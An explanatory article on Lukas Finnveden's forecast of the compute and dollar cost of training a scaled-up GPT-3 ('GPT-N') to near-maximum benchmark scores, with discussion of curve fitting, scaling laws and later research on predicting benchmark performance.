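# Forecasting what it costs to train larger GPT-style language models to a given benchmark performance

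## What is being estimated

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. OpenAI built GPT-3 in much the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, but made it more than a hundred times larger. The larger model could translate, answer trivia questions and do some arithmetic, although it had been trained only to predict text. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested eight models of different sizes and found that scores rose fairly steadily with size. This raised the questions of how far scores could rise, and what it would cost to train a model large enough to reach that limit.

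In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a December 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Finnveden estimated the cost of training a language model that would score near the maximum on the benchmarks used to evaluate GPT-3. The model, "GPT-N", is a hypothetical successor to GPT-3 that developers would train the same way with more parameters, data and compute. He estimated that it would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, and roughly $1 to 10 billion after some years of progress in hardware and methods.

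### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them and GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Before a model processes text, a program cuts it into fragments called tokens, with roughly 1.4 tokens per English word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or a little over 200 billion words. At each step of training, the model produces probabilities for the next token. The training program compares them with the token that actually follows, then adjusts all the parameters to make that token slightly more probable.

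Cross-entropy loss, or loss for short, measures how badly a model predicts text held back from its training. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better, but the loss cannot reach zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Finnveden puts the loss of a model about the size of GPT-2 at 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% on the correct token (e^−2.2 ≈ 0.11).

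Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, a run takes about six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would need a century for that, so developers use thousands of chips at once. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s (operations per second), which is easy to confuse with FLOP. Because training runs involve so many operations, forecasters usually compare them in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

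GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that, in the description of the explainer *Very Very Large Transformers* (2020), turns a string of text into a sequence of numerical representations. Every token starts out as a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. A stack of layers then revises these lists, and each layer has two parts:

- **Attention** moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a weight for every earlier token in the text, and it uses the weights to mix their numbers into the token's own list. This is how "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings".
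- **The feed-forward part** processes each token's list separately, with the same large block of parameters for every token. Most of GPT-3's parameters sit in these blocks.

Doubling the length of a text doubles the feed-forward work but roughly quadruples the number of token-to-token comparisons in attention, because twice as many tokens are each compared with twice as many others. The Performer, a design from 2020, replaces those comparisons with an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to length, and leaves the feed-forward part unchanged.

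### What a near-maximum score would mean

GPT-style models are trained to predict the next token, but the benchmarks test them on other tasks, which researchers call downstream tasks. To get GPT-3 to do one of these, a tester writes an input whose most likely continuation is the answer, which Rohin Shah describes as "prompt programming" in *Alignment Newsletter* #152. In few-shot testing, the input also contains up to about a hundred worked examples before the question, and the model's parameters stay fixed. This is a harder test than fine-tuning, where developers train the model further on thousands of examples of one task and it can learn quirks of that dataset.

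Finnveden used GPT-3's few-shot results in 11 categories. Some, such as trivia, mostly test memory. Others ask a question about a given paragraph (how much more than the estimate did the painting sell for?) or ask which of two people a pronoun refers to. One dataset asks practical questions, such as whether to stretch a hair net or a solid seal over the vacuum cleaner to find something lost on the carpet. Other tasks include translation, arithmetic and unscrambling letters. GPT-3 did worst on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. To make the categories comparable, Finnveden rescaled each one so that guessing scores 0 and the best attainable result scores 1. A near-maximum GPT-N is one whose average normalised score is close to 1. He sets no exact cut-off for "close-to-optimal" performance, which accounts for some of the vagueness in the dollar figures.

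None of these tests is hard for a capable human, and none directly measures long-term planning or the ability to come up with new scientific ideas. Finnveden's best guess was that a model with such scores would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks, but he expected that companies could quite easily adapt it to customer service, scheduling, copy-editing and routine programming. He regards his cost estimate as a very shaky upper bound on the cost of automating these jobs, because scaling up GPT-3 is only one way to do it and companies will presumably choose the cheapest.

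He also had a more theoretical interest in the number. Ajeya Cotra had recently circulated a draft report on when AI might transform society, which used the amount of computation in the human brain to estimate how many parameters such an AI would need. Finnveden's curves approach the maximum at around 10¹⁵ parameters, close to Cotra's median. Asya Bergal, who summarised his post for *Alignment Newsletter* #136 in February 2021, found the agreement noteworthy because the two estimates were derived so differently. But the agreement is weaker support than it may seem, since Cotra's 80% interval ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters.

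### The forecast of 2020

The forecast starts with an estimate of how much more training compute is needed. Finnveden fitted curves to the benchmark scores, extended them, and concluded that near-maximum performance would take at least about three orders of magnitude more. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought another hundredfold after that "might do it". He thought success was more likely than not only with an increase of five to six orders of magnitude.

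He priced computation at 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which puts GPT-3's training run at about $1.3 million. A thousand times as much compute would cost about $1.3 billion, and 100,000 to a million times as much would cost $130 billion to $1.3 trillion. These match his rounded figures of $1 billion and $100 billion to $1 trillion. For comparison, he put total investment in OpenAI at that time at around $2 billion and Google's cash reserves at around $130 billion. At 2020 prices and with 2020 methods, even a very rich company could barely have paid for the low end of the likely range.

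Finnveden then reduced the cost estimate twice. The first reduction, of "maybe an order of magnitude or so", accounts for better software and possible shortages of data. He would not have been surprised by architectures or training methods that were ten to a hundred times more compute-efficient within five years. But he also thought that good text might run short, and that less efficient sources of data could make training up to ten times more expensive. A hundredfold efficiency gain with the full data penalty gives a net factor of ten, as does a tenfold gain with no penalty. Less favorable combinations could give no net reduction. The factor of ten lowers the cost to about $10 to 100 billion. The second reduction, for cheaper hardware over the following 5 to 10 years, is about another factor of ten.

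| Stage of the estimate | Compute relative to GPT-3, with 2020 methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least that could be enough, 2020 prices | about 1,000 times | about $1 billion |
| More likely than not enough, 2020 prices | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Same performance, after software gains net of data shortages | as above | about $10 to 100 billion |
| Same performance, after 5 to 10 years of cheaper hardware as well | as above | about $1 to 10 billion |

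One billion dollars appears at both the top and the bottom of this table, but the two figures refer to different things. The top figure is what a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have cost in 2020, an amount of compute Finnveden thought was probably too little. The bottom figure is the optimistic end of his range for what a much stronger model might cost later.

He openly acknowledged that these forecasts are shaky. Extrapolations get less reliable the further they extend, and he expected many of the benchmarks to remain unbeaten after the next hundredfold increase in compute, so the predictions that matter lie far outside the data. He extrapolated anyway because there was little else to go on.

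### The question about the Performer

In a comment on *Alignment Newsletter* #136, a reader asked whether the predicted cost was for the "classical Transformer", arguing that newer designs like the Performer should need substantially less compute and therefore cost less. The reply was that one should generally account for improvements in hardware and software. It cited Finnveden's remark about methods that might become one or two orders of magnitude more efficient and the two price ranges in Bergal's summary, and explained that the range of $1 to 10 billion is "meant to include things like the Performer".

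The reader is right that the range of $100 billion to $1 trillion assumes a standard transformer. But the range of $1 to 10 billion already includes the saving from the Performer, as the reply says, so subtracting that saving again would count it twice.

Finnveden's post doesn't mention the Performer and makes a single rough allowance for all software improvements, whether in architecture or training method. The exchange leaves open how much of that allowance a design like the Performer could supply. If efficient attention alone cut training compute by a factor of ten, it would account for the whole net reduction. If it cut compute by only 10%, nearly all of the reduction would have to come from elsewhere, and anyone who doubted the other improvements would have good reason to doubt the final figure too.

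### The cost formula

A short formula keeps these effects apart:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{G \times P}$$

Here C is the training compute needed with today's methods, in FLOP. G is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance. P is price-performance, in FLOP per dollar. Finnveden takes 2020 as "today", so G starts at 1 and P at 2.4 × 10¹⁷.

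At the low end of his likely range, 100,000 times GPT-3's compute, C is about 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and with G = 1 the cost is about $130 billion. Setting G to 10 lowers it to $13 billion. If P also rises tenfold, to 2.4 × 10¹⁸, the cost is $1.3 billion. The same adjustments bring the high end to $13 billion. G is a net figure here because Finnveden had already weighed the possible data shortage against the gains from software. The Performer also counts toward G, and a cheaper chip counts toward P.

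Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error in any of its three terms shifts the cost by a factor of ten. C is the least certain term. Finnveden thought three orders of magnitude barely possible and put the top of his likely range at six. That thousandfold difference is larger than the combined reduction he expected from software and hardware.

The formula covers the computation for one training run. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data collection, as well as the cost of using the model afterwards, which Finnveden treated separately. OpenAI was then charging one cent per 250 tokens of GPT-3's output. If the price rose in proportion to size, a model about 180 times larger would cost a cent per word. Freelance writers typically charge 3 to 30 cents per word, but Finnveden thought a cent per word could still make the model too expensive for many small jobs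 as long as it was worse than people at every task, unless hardware and algorithms brought the price down.

A fall in cost from $100 billion–$1 trillion to $1–10 billion is a hundredfold reduction. If it takes ten years, costs must fall by a factor of 100^(1/10), or about 1.6, every year. At that pace, a run that costs $100 million one year would cost $63 million the next, and the cost of a given performance would halve every 18 months. If it takes five years, the annual factor is 100^(1/5), or about 2.5, so the same run would cost $40 million the next year and the cost would halve every 9 months.

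If hardware and software each contributed a tenfold improvement over the same 5 to 10 years, each would have to improve by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 a year. This rate depends on Bergal's reading of the forecast, which gives both improvements the same schedule. Finnveden's own conclusion applies the 5 to 10 years only to hardware and gives no date for the net software gain.

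## From a benchmark score to a required loss

Finnveden estimated C, the least certain term in the cost formula, in two steps. He first estimated the loss at which a model's benchmark scores would come close to the maximum, and then the compute needed to reach that loss. The first step uses results from only eight models, so its estimate depends a good deal on how he prepared their scores and what curve he fitted to them.

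### Putting eleven categories on one scale

Raw scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. A model that guesses will get 25% on questions with four options, and close to nothing on trivia questions where it has to produce the answer itself. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden corrected for this by rescaling each score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

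Chance is the score a model would get by answering randomly or by always giving the most common answer. Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above human performance wherever he had a human result. If people get 90% on a four-option benchmark, for example, the maximum is about 95%. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly then has a normalised score of (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 0.5.

Finnveden calls the procedure "quite rough", and the maximum score is the roughest part. Translation benchmarks use BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. He found no good data on the maximum attainable BLEU score and somewhat arbitrarily guessed 55. With that maximum, a BLEU score of 33 becomes 0.6. If the true maximum were 45, it would become 0.73.

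A language researcher who commented on the post noted that human scores on many datasets fall short of 100% largely because the questions are ambiguous and the labellers disagreed. Above a certain score, such a dataset is no longer useful for distinguishing better models from worse ones. A normalised score of 1 may then only mean that a model has reached the limit of what the benchmark can measure, which is another reason not to assume that a GPT-N scoring near the maximum has human ability.

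Finnveden gave each of the 11 categories equal weight in the overall average. This matters because arithmetic has ten benchmarks, while the average category has about 4.5, so a plain average over benchmarks would have given arithmetic about a fifth of the weight. Arithmetic scores rise sharply in the largest models, and the plain average rises sharply with them. Extending that curve would have made near-maximum scores look closer, and cheaper to reach, than the other tasks suggest. With equal category weights, arithmetic counts for one eleventh of the average, and the late acceleration is much milder. The drawback is that SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests, counts only as much as a single set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

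### Why the horizontal axis shows loss

Brown and colleagues plotted the scores of eight GPT-3 models against their number of parameters. OpenAI trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens, which is 200 tokens per parameter for a model the size of GPT-2 and fewer than two for the largest, GPT-3 itself. The small models were trained on far more text than was efficient, which made them unusually good for their size, while the largest barely got enough. Extending these curves to larger models would be the simplest forecast, but the curves are too flat and understate how much a model gains from being larger when its developers also choose a suitable amount of text.

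Finnveden avoided this problem by plotting scores against loss, which already reflects both the size of a model and the amount of text it has seen. This works only if two models with the same loss do about equally well on the benchmarks, even when one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. Finnveden assumed that neither kind of model would do systematically better, and hoped that deviations on single benchmarks would average out. He didn't have to assume that all tasks improve at the same rate.

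He also used the logarithm of the loss. In the scaling laws that OpenAI had published, loss falls as a power of compute, L = k × C^−a, where k and a are constants that researchers fit to data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\ln L = \ln k - a \ln C$$

which is a straight line. Moving a fixed distance along the axis therefore always means multiplying compute by the same factor, and Finnveden could relabel the axis in parameters, tokens, FLOP or dollars without redrawing the curves.

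On these axes, performance in most categories rose in roughly straight lines, with surprisingly similar slopes and starting points. Finnveden thought this similarity was partly a selection effect, since researchers pick benchmarks that are suitably difficult for current models.

### Straight lines and sigmoids

A normalised score can't rise above 1, so a linear trend can't continue forever. Finnveden expected progress on a typical task to follow some kind of S-curve, in which the model at first does no better than guessing, then improves quickly as it picks up useful heuristics, and finally improves slowly as it nears the maximum score. But it is hard to tell from noisy data when an S-curve will start to flatten unless some of the data come from after that point, and for most categories he had no such data.

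He therefore fitted both straight lines and sigmoids, which are symmetrical S-curves that run from 0 to 1 and are steepest at 0.5. He thought the lines might be decent predictions up to about 90%, but would probably reach higher scores too soon because real progress would slow down first. He preferred the sigmoids as a median guess, although he suspected they were more likely to underestimate performance than to overestimate it. A sigmoid starts to flatten after 0.5, while the actual scores still looked quite straight. He gave some weight to the possibility that they would stay straight until 80 or 90%, though he called this "really just speculation".

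The straight line probably underestimates the cost of the last few points, and the sigmoid probably overestimates it if Finnveden's hunch is right.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a model with a loss of 2.2 has an average normalised score of 0.40, and that a larger one with a loss of 1.75 has a score of 0.60. Write s for the score and L for the loss. The straight line through these two points, with the logarithm of loss on the horizontal axis, is

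$$s = 0.5 + 0.874 \ln\left(\frac{1.96}{L}\right)$$

and the sigmoid through the same two points is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + (L/1.96)^{3.54}}$$

To find the loss that a target score requires, we solve each formula for L. For a target of 0.9, the sigmoid gives (L/1.96)^3.54 = 1/9, so L is about 1.06.

| Target score | Required loss, straight line | Required loss, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.56 | 1.54 |
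| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| 0.95 | 1.17 | 0.85 |

The two curves hardly differ at 0.7. By 0.95 they are far apart, even though they fit the data equally well.

Suppose that developers aim for a loss of 1.06 and the model ends up 5% above it, at 1.11. On the sigmoid, the score drops from 0.90 to 0.88, because the curve is nearly flat there. In the steep middle of the curve, a 5% error in the loss lowers the score by more than four points. The straight line is equally steep everywhere, so the same error lowers the score by about four points wherever it occurs.

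A flat curve makes it easy to predict a score from the loss but hard to work out the loss needed for a given score. Raising the target from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the required loss on the sigmoid by 19%. Finnveden's target had no exact cut-off, and his ceilings could easily be off by five points. Noise in the scores also affects the required loss. If the larger model had scored 0.58 instead of 0.60, the loss required for 0.9 would have been 0.97, and if it had scored 0.62, 1.13. A single noisy score has less influence with eight models than with two, but the far end of the curve still moves much more than the data do. Because loss falls only slowly as compute grows, even a modest change in the required loss greatly changes the cost of training.

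The loss of 1.06 in this example may also be impossible to reach. If the loss could not fall below 1.2, for instance, no amount of compute would achieve the loss that the sigmoid requires. Finnveden was aware of this, and expected that if the loss began to level off, benchmark scores would keep improving with compute roughly as before. He thought the steadiest relationship would be between the reducible loss and the part of the benchmark error that a model could still eliminate. So the very low losses in his extrapolation are best read as stand-ins for amounts of training compute.

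### Tasks that break the pattern

Scores in three categories did not rise even roughly in a straight line. In arithmetic and word scrambling, the smaller models made no progress, while the larger ones improved very fast. On ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, even the full-sized GPT-3 had only just begun to improve. Finnveden fitted no straight lines to these three categories, though he kept them in the average, and he fitted no sigmoid to ANLI.

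He thought the gains in arithmetic and scrambling were sudden because the tasks are narrow. Once a model starts to learn the trick, it can apply it to nearly every question. If he is right, a broad average is unlikely to jump in the same way, because a model would have to learn many tricks at once.

A reader of the post offered an explanation based on tokens. GPT-3 receives text as tokens rather than individual letters or digits, and nothing in a token shows how it is spelled. A four-digit number might be one token or two. To unscramble a word or add two numbers, the model must first have memorised which characters make up a great many tokens. The reader predicted that if developers split numbers into single digits, or fed the model one character at a time, the curves would be much smoother and far smaller models would match GPT-3. Neither he nor Finnveden tested this in the exchange. If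 he is right, most of the compute GPT-3 needed before it could do arithmetic was due to an awkward way of encoding text, and developers could avoid needing it by changing the encoding.

GPT-3's poor results on ANLI are harder to explain away. In each of three rounds, the benchmark's creators trained a model on all the questions so far and then paid people to write new ones that this model would get wrong. Finnveden assumed that this procedure explains the poor results, though he wouldn't have predicted that GPT-3 would do so badly. The language researcher who had commented on ceilings added that ANLI was easier for GPT-3 than a full adversarial test would be, because people wrote the questions to defeat earlier models. In a full test they would search for questions that GPT-3 itself gets wrong, and even its small improvement might disappear.

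A model with perfect scores in ten categories and zero on ANLI would average 10/11, or 91%. Extrapolating the average to the high nineties therefore assumes that ANLI scores will eventually start to rise like the others, and in 2020 there was very little evidence for that.

### Broken power laws

In 2023, after Finnveden had added newer models to his graphs, the machine-learning researcher Ethan Caballero objected to the sigmoids. He argued that they do not extrapolate the behaviour of neural networks accurately, and that Finnveden should use a "broken neural scaling law", a formula that Caballero and colleagues had proposed. With a single break, it is

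$$Q = M - h\,C^{-p}\left[1 + (C/T)^{1/w}\right]^{-qw}$$

Q is the score, C is compute, M is the limit that the score approaches, and h scales the distance between Q and M. That distance is roughly proportional to C^(−p) when compute is far below T and to C^(−(p + q)) when it is far above T. On a log-log plot, the distance forms two nearly straight lines joined by a smooth bend, and w determines how gradual the bend is. Researchers can add more bends if one doesn't fit the data.

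In practice, a broken power law differs from a sigmoid because its second stretch is independent of its first. A sigmoid is symmetrical, so how fast scores rise above chance also determines how fast they approach the maximum. Finnveden understood the objection this way and found it plausible that the late climb can't be predicted well from the early one. But he thought that fitting a broken power law would roughly mean drawing a line through the last few points, and his data were much too noisy for that. As a compromise, he suggested fitting a power law only to the scores above roughly 50%. Caballero referred him to a fitting procedure in an appendix to Caballero's own paper.

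Finnveden had data from eight models in 2020, which favours his sigmoid over the formula above. The sigmoid has two adjustable constants, one for position and one for steepness, while the formula has six. A curve with six constants can pass very close to eight points even if it has the wrong shape.

Whether broken power laws do better when there is plenty of data is a separate matter, and later experiments have given them a mixed record. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared Caballero's formula with a much simpler one:

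$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is again accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tasks so that guessing gives 0, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. This curve is also S-shaped, but asymmetrical. When Q is close to 1, −log Q is nearly equal to the remaining error, so the error shrinks as a power of compute, as Finnveden had expected.

The Apple team trained models at 48 levels of compute and fitted both formulas to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The two-constant formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks and the broken power law on the other six, sometimes by a wide margin. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the broken power law missed by 5.6 percentage points and the two-constant formula by 1.9. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last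 word of a passage, the broken power law missed by 0.4 points and the two-constant formula by 2.6. So Caballero was right that a symmetrical sigmoid isn't the only reasonable choice, but his broken power law isn't reliably better than the simpler two-constant formula.

### With or without the loss in between

Finnveden's method is an example of two-stage prediction, in which one formula gives the loss from compute and another gives the score from the loss. The alternative is to predict scores directly from compute. Two-stage prediction has the advantages that the first formula is well established and that models trained on different mixtures of size and data can be compared on the same axis. Its disadvantage is that errors can come from two formulas instead of one.

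The first large test of such forecasts was Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spread over five orders of magnitude of compute, with results on two broad collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU. The procedure was close to Finnveden's. It used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then a sigmoid to predict the score from the loss. To check the method, the study fitted the curve without the strongest models and compared its predictions with their actual results. When those models were one order of magnitude of compute beyond the rest, predictions of overall scores were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew gradually with distance.

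Single tasks were less predictable. Epoch AI could predict more than half of them to within 10%, but its predictions for some were much further off. This supports Finnveden's decision to rely on an average over many tasks. It also shows how far he was extrapolating, since he put the chance of success above 50% only after an increase of five to six orders of magnitude. The study projected that BIG-Bench scores could pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 200 times GPT-3's training compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

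Krajewski and colleagues compared direct and two-stage prediction on their own models. Averaged over the benchmarks, the simple direct formula was off by 1.5 percentage points and the direct broken power law by 2.0. Two-stage prediction was off by 4.4 points with a straight line from loss to accuracy and by 4.7 with a sigmoid. They attribute the larger two-stage errors to compounding, in which a small error in the predicted loss becomes a larger one in the predicted score. As evidence, they say the two-stage curves often fit the training data better and still extrapolate worse, but their own averages show those curves fitting the training data worse too. Perhaps neither a straight line nor a sigmoid described well how accuracy depended on loss in these models, in which case a better second formula would close part of the gap.

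Finnveden could hardly have taken the direct route anyway. The simple direct formula requires models that all have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, and in GPT-3's family that ratio varies enormously. Krajewski and colleagues have a second version for models with different ratios:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This version, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, was off by 1.8 points on held-out runs. But all eight of OpenAI's models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the second term would have been the same for all of them, and no fit could have shown how scores change with more text. That information had to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the scaling laws for loss. The Apple experiments are also small compared with the forecast. Their largest runs used less compute than GPT-3, and their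 extrapolations never reached one order of magnitude.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide an estimate of the error from the second stage alone in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, although that was not their main aim. They trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks over the last 80% of its training run from the first 20%. They also fitted a logistic curve, which is a sigmoid with adjustable ends, from loss to accuracy for each task. They gave this curve the true future loss, so the first stage contributed no error. Its predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average, compared with 1.99 for the neural network.

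Hu and colleagues found that about 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that takes the history of scores as input. The rest came from giving the network the probabilities of some 256,000 individual tokens. Adding the average loss did not help once the network had the history of scores. They also tested broken power laws, which did better than the logistic curve on four of the ten benchmark groups they list and worse on the other six. Both kinds of formula had around four times as much error on model families outside the fitted data as on new runs of familiar models. This larger error does not directly affect Finnveden's forecast, because his GPT-N is by definition trained in the same way as GPT-3, but it could affect any comparison with GPT-3's real successors.

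These forecasts all concern the remainder of a single run, and the language models had at most 12 billion parameters. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to find a better intermediate quantity than loss, though the same restriction applies to their work. Ordinary loss measures how well a model predicts general text, most of which has nothing to do with the task. They instead ran models on written-out solutions to the benchmark questions and recorded, for example, how often the next token of the solution was among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the steps of a written solution fairly well, so these measures improve before the scores do.

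Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and predicted its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with their measures, 5.9 with ordinary loss and 5.5 with compute alone. Predicting directly from compute therefore had no clear advantage over predicting from loss in this experiment, in contrast to the Apple results. However, the experiment covered only one model, and Patel and colleagues' measures beat every alternative on just five of the ten benchmarks.

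Another experiment in the same paper bears on Finnveden's central assumption. The researchers ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared this with their ranking on hard reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it rose to 0.81 with a combination of the new measures. Loss is evidently a poor guide to reasoning performance when models differ in their training data and in what their developers did after pretraining. Finnveden needed it only to compare models from one family, which is much easier.

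The relationship between compute and scores can also shift over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for several thousand models that developers had trained further after pretraining. To estimate how well the best models do at each level of pretraining compute, they fitted sigmoids to the 98th percentile of scores. The sigmoid predicted later models' scores slightly better than a more flexible curve did. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models also held for the next period's to within 2 percentage points. On difficult mathematics, the best attainable score at a given amount of compute kept rising. Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons only within the range of compute that their curves covered, so the results show that a sigmoid describes the data well but provide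 little evidence about how far it can be extrapolated.

### When the small models score near zero

All of these methods need some progress to extrapolate from. If every model in the sample scores near zero, as most of GPT-3's family did on ANLI, many curves fit the data equally well. For example, in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on a set of competition mathematics problems and used it to predict the largest model's score. The prediction was close to 100%, but the model scored 12%.

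Their solution is to make the benchmark easier by degrees. A tester can show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words blanked out, or can let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. With enough help even small models start to get answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. In its simplest form the fitted formula is

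$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where σ is the standard sigmoid, C is the logarithm of compute and H is the level of help. The full version adds adjustable upper and lower limits. Extra help has the same effect in this formula as extra compute, so the small models with hints supply the part of the curve that is missing without them. To predict the score of a large model on the real benchmark, one sets H to zero.

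van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a series of models that differed only in scale. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same small models was off by 13 points, and it was still off by 12 when they added models of up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

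A thousandfold extrapolation with an error of 3 points is much better than Finnveden could have hoped for in 2020, and it covers the three orders of magnitude that he considered the bare minimum. But it depended on a lot of extra data. The researchers trained most of the smaller models three times with different random starting points and averaged the results, whereas Finnveden had one model of each size. When the researchers used only one model for most levels of compute, the method's average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every question, which is easy to supply for arithmetic but much less natural for a benchmark like ANLI, where the answer is a single judgement about whether one statement fits with another.

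## From the loss to training compute

Finnveden's curves give the loss a model needs for a near-maximum benchmark score. To convert that loss into training compute, he had to know how many parameters and how much text a model needs to reach it, and how many operations it takes to train a model of that size on that much text. The number of operations is easy to work out, but the parameters and text depend on scaling laws, which researchers have revised a good deal since 2020.

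### Six operations per parameter per token

When a transformer processes a token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. With N parameters, this forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count the backward pass as twice the work of the forward pass, or 4N operations. For D training tokens the total is

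$$C \approx 6ND$$

For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 6ND rule leaves out the token-to-token comparisons in attention, which are a small part of the compute unless the context is very long. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared the rule with a fuller count that includes them. For six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, the fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. An error of 10% is negligible in a forecast that spans several orders of magnitude.

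### Two laws that contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted several formulas to the resulting losses. Two of them could serve Finnveden's purpose. The compute law gives the lowest loss that a developer can reach with C operations, if text is unlimited and the split between parameters and tokens is compute-optimal (the split that gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute):

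$$L(C) = \left(\frac{2.7 \times 10^{28}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The size-and-data law gives the loss of a model with N parameters that trains on D distinct tokens, with as many passes over them as it takes for the loss to stop improving:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. N_c and D_c depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning.

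According to the compute law, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The recommended way to spend the increase is mostly on a larger model, so the number of tokens grows only about 1.9-fold. But the amount of training text limits how low the loss can go, however large the model is. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that when text grows this slowly, the limit falls by only about 7% for every tenfold increase in compute. The predicted loss must therefore eventually drop below the limit, and beyond that point at least one of the laws is wrong.

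"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" puts the crossing at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10²⁴ FLOP, and cautions that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. This amount of compute is only about three times what was used to train GPT-3, so nearly all of Finnveden's forecast lies beyond the crossing.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* relies on an explanation that OpenAI researchers suggested. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer passes (epochs) over the text before they converge. The compute law reflects this trend and extends it indefinitely, but the trend has to stop because a model can't converge in less than one pass. Beyond that point, the size-and-data law should give the right loss, and the compute should be 6ND for a single pass.

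### The cheapest model for a given loss

Many combinations of N and D give the same loss, and Finnveden looked for the one with the smallest product 6ND. Write u for the parameter term in the brackets, (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D), and v for the data term, D_c/D. A fixed loss fixes their sum, since

$$u + v = L^{1/\alpha_D}$$

The product ND is proportional to u^(−α_D/α_N) × v^(−1), and under this constraint it is smallest when u/v = α_D/α_N. With the constants above, the parameter term makes up 58% of the sum and the data term 42%. Solving for N and D gives

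$$N \approx 1.35 \times 10^{14}\,L^{-13.2}, \qquad D \approx 4.2 \times 10^{13}\,L^{-9.7}$$

and therefore

$$C = 6ND \approx 3.4 \times 10^{28}\,L^{-22.9}$$

For a loss of 1.8, this works out to 59 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens and 5 × 10²² FLOP.

When tested on GPT-3, the method gives only about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI used to reach that model's loss. Finnveden attributes the gap to GPT-3 still being below the crossing point. A model of that size needs several passes over its text to get the full benefit, while the formula counts only one. He expected the error to shrink for larger models, so he thought the method was unlikely to underestimate their compute by more than a factor of six. A sixfold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of only 8% in loss.

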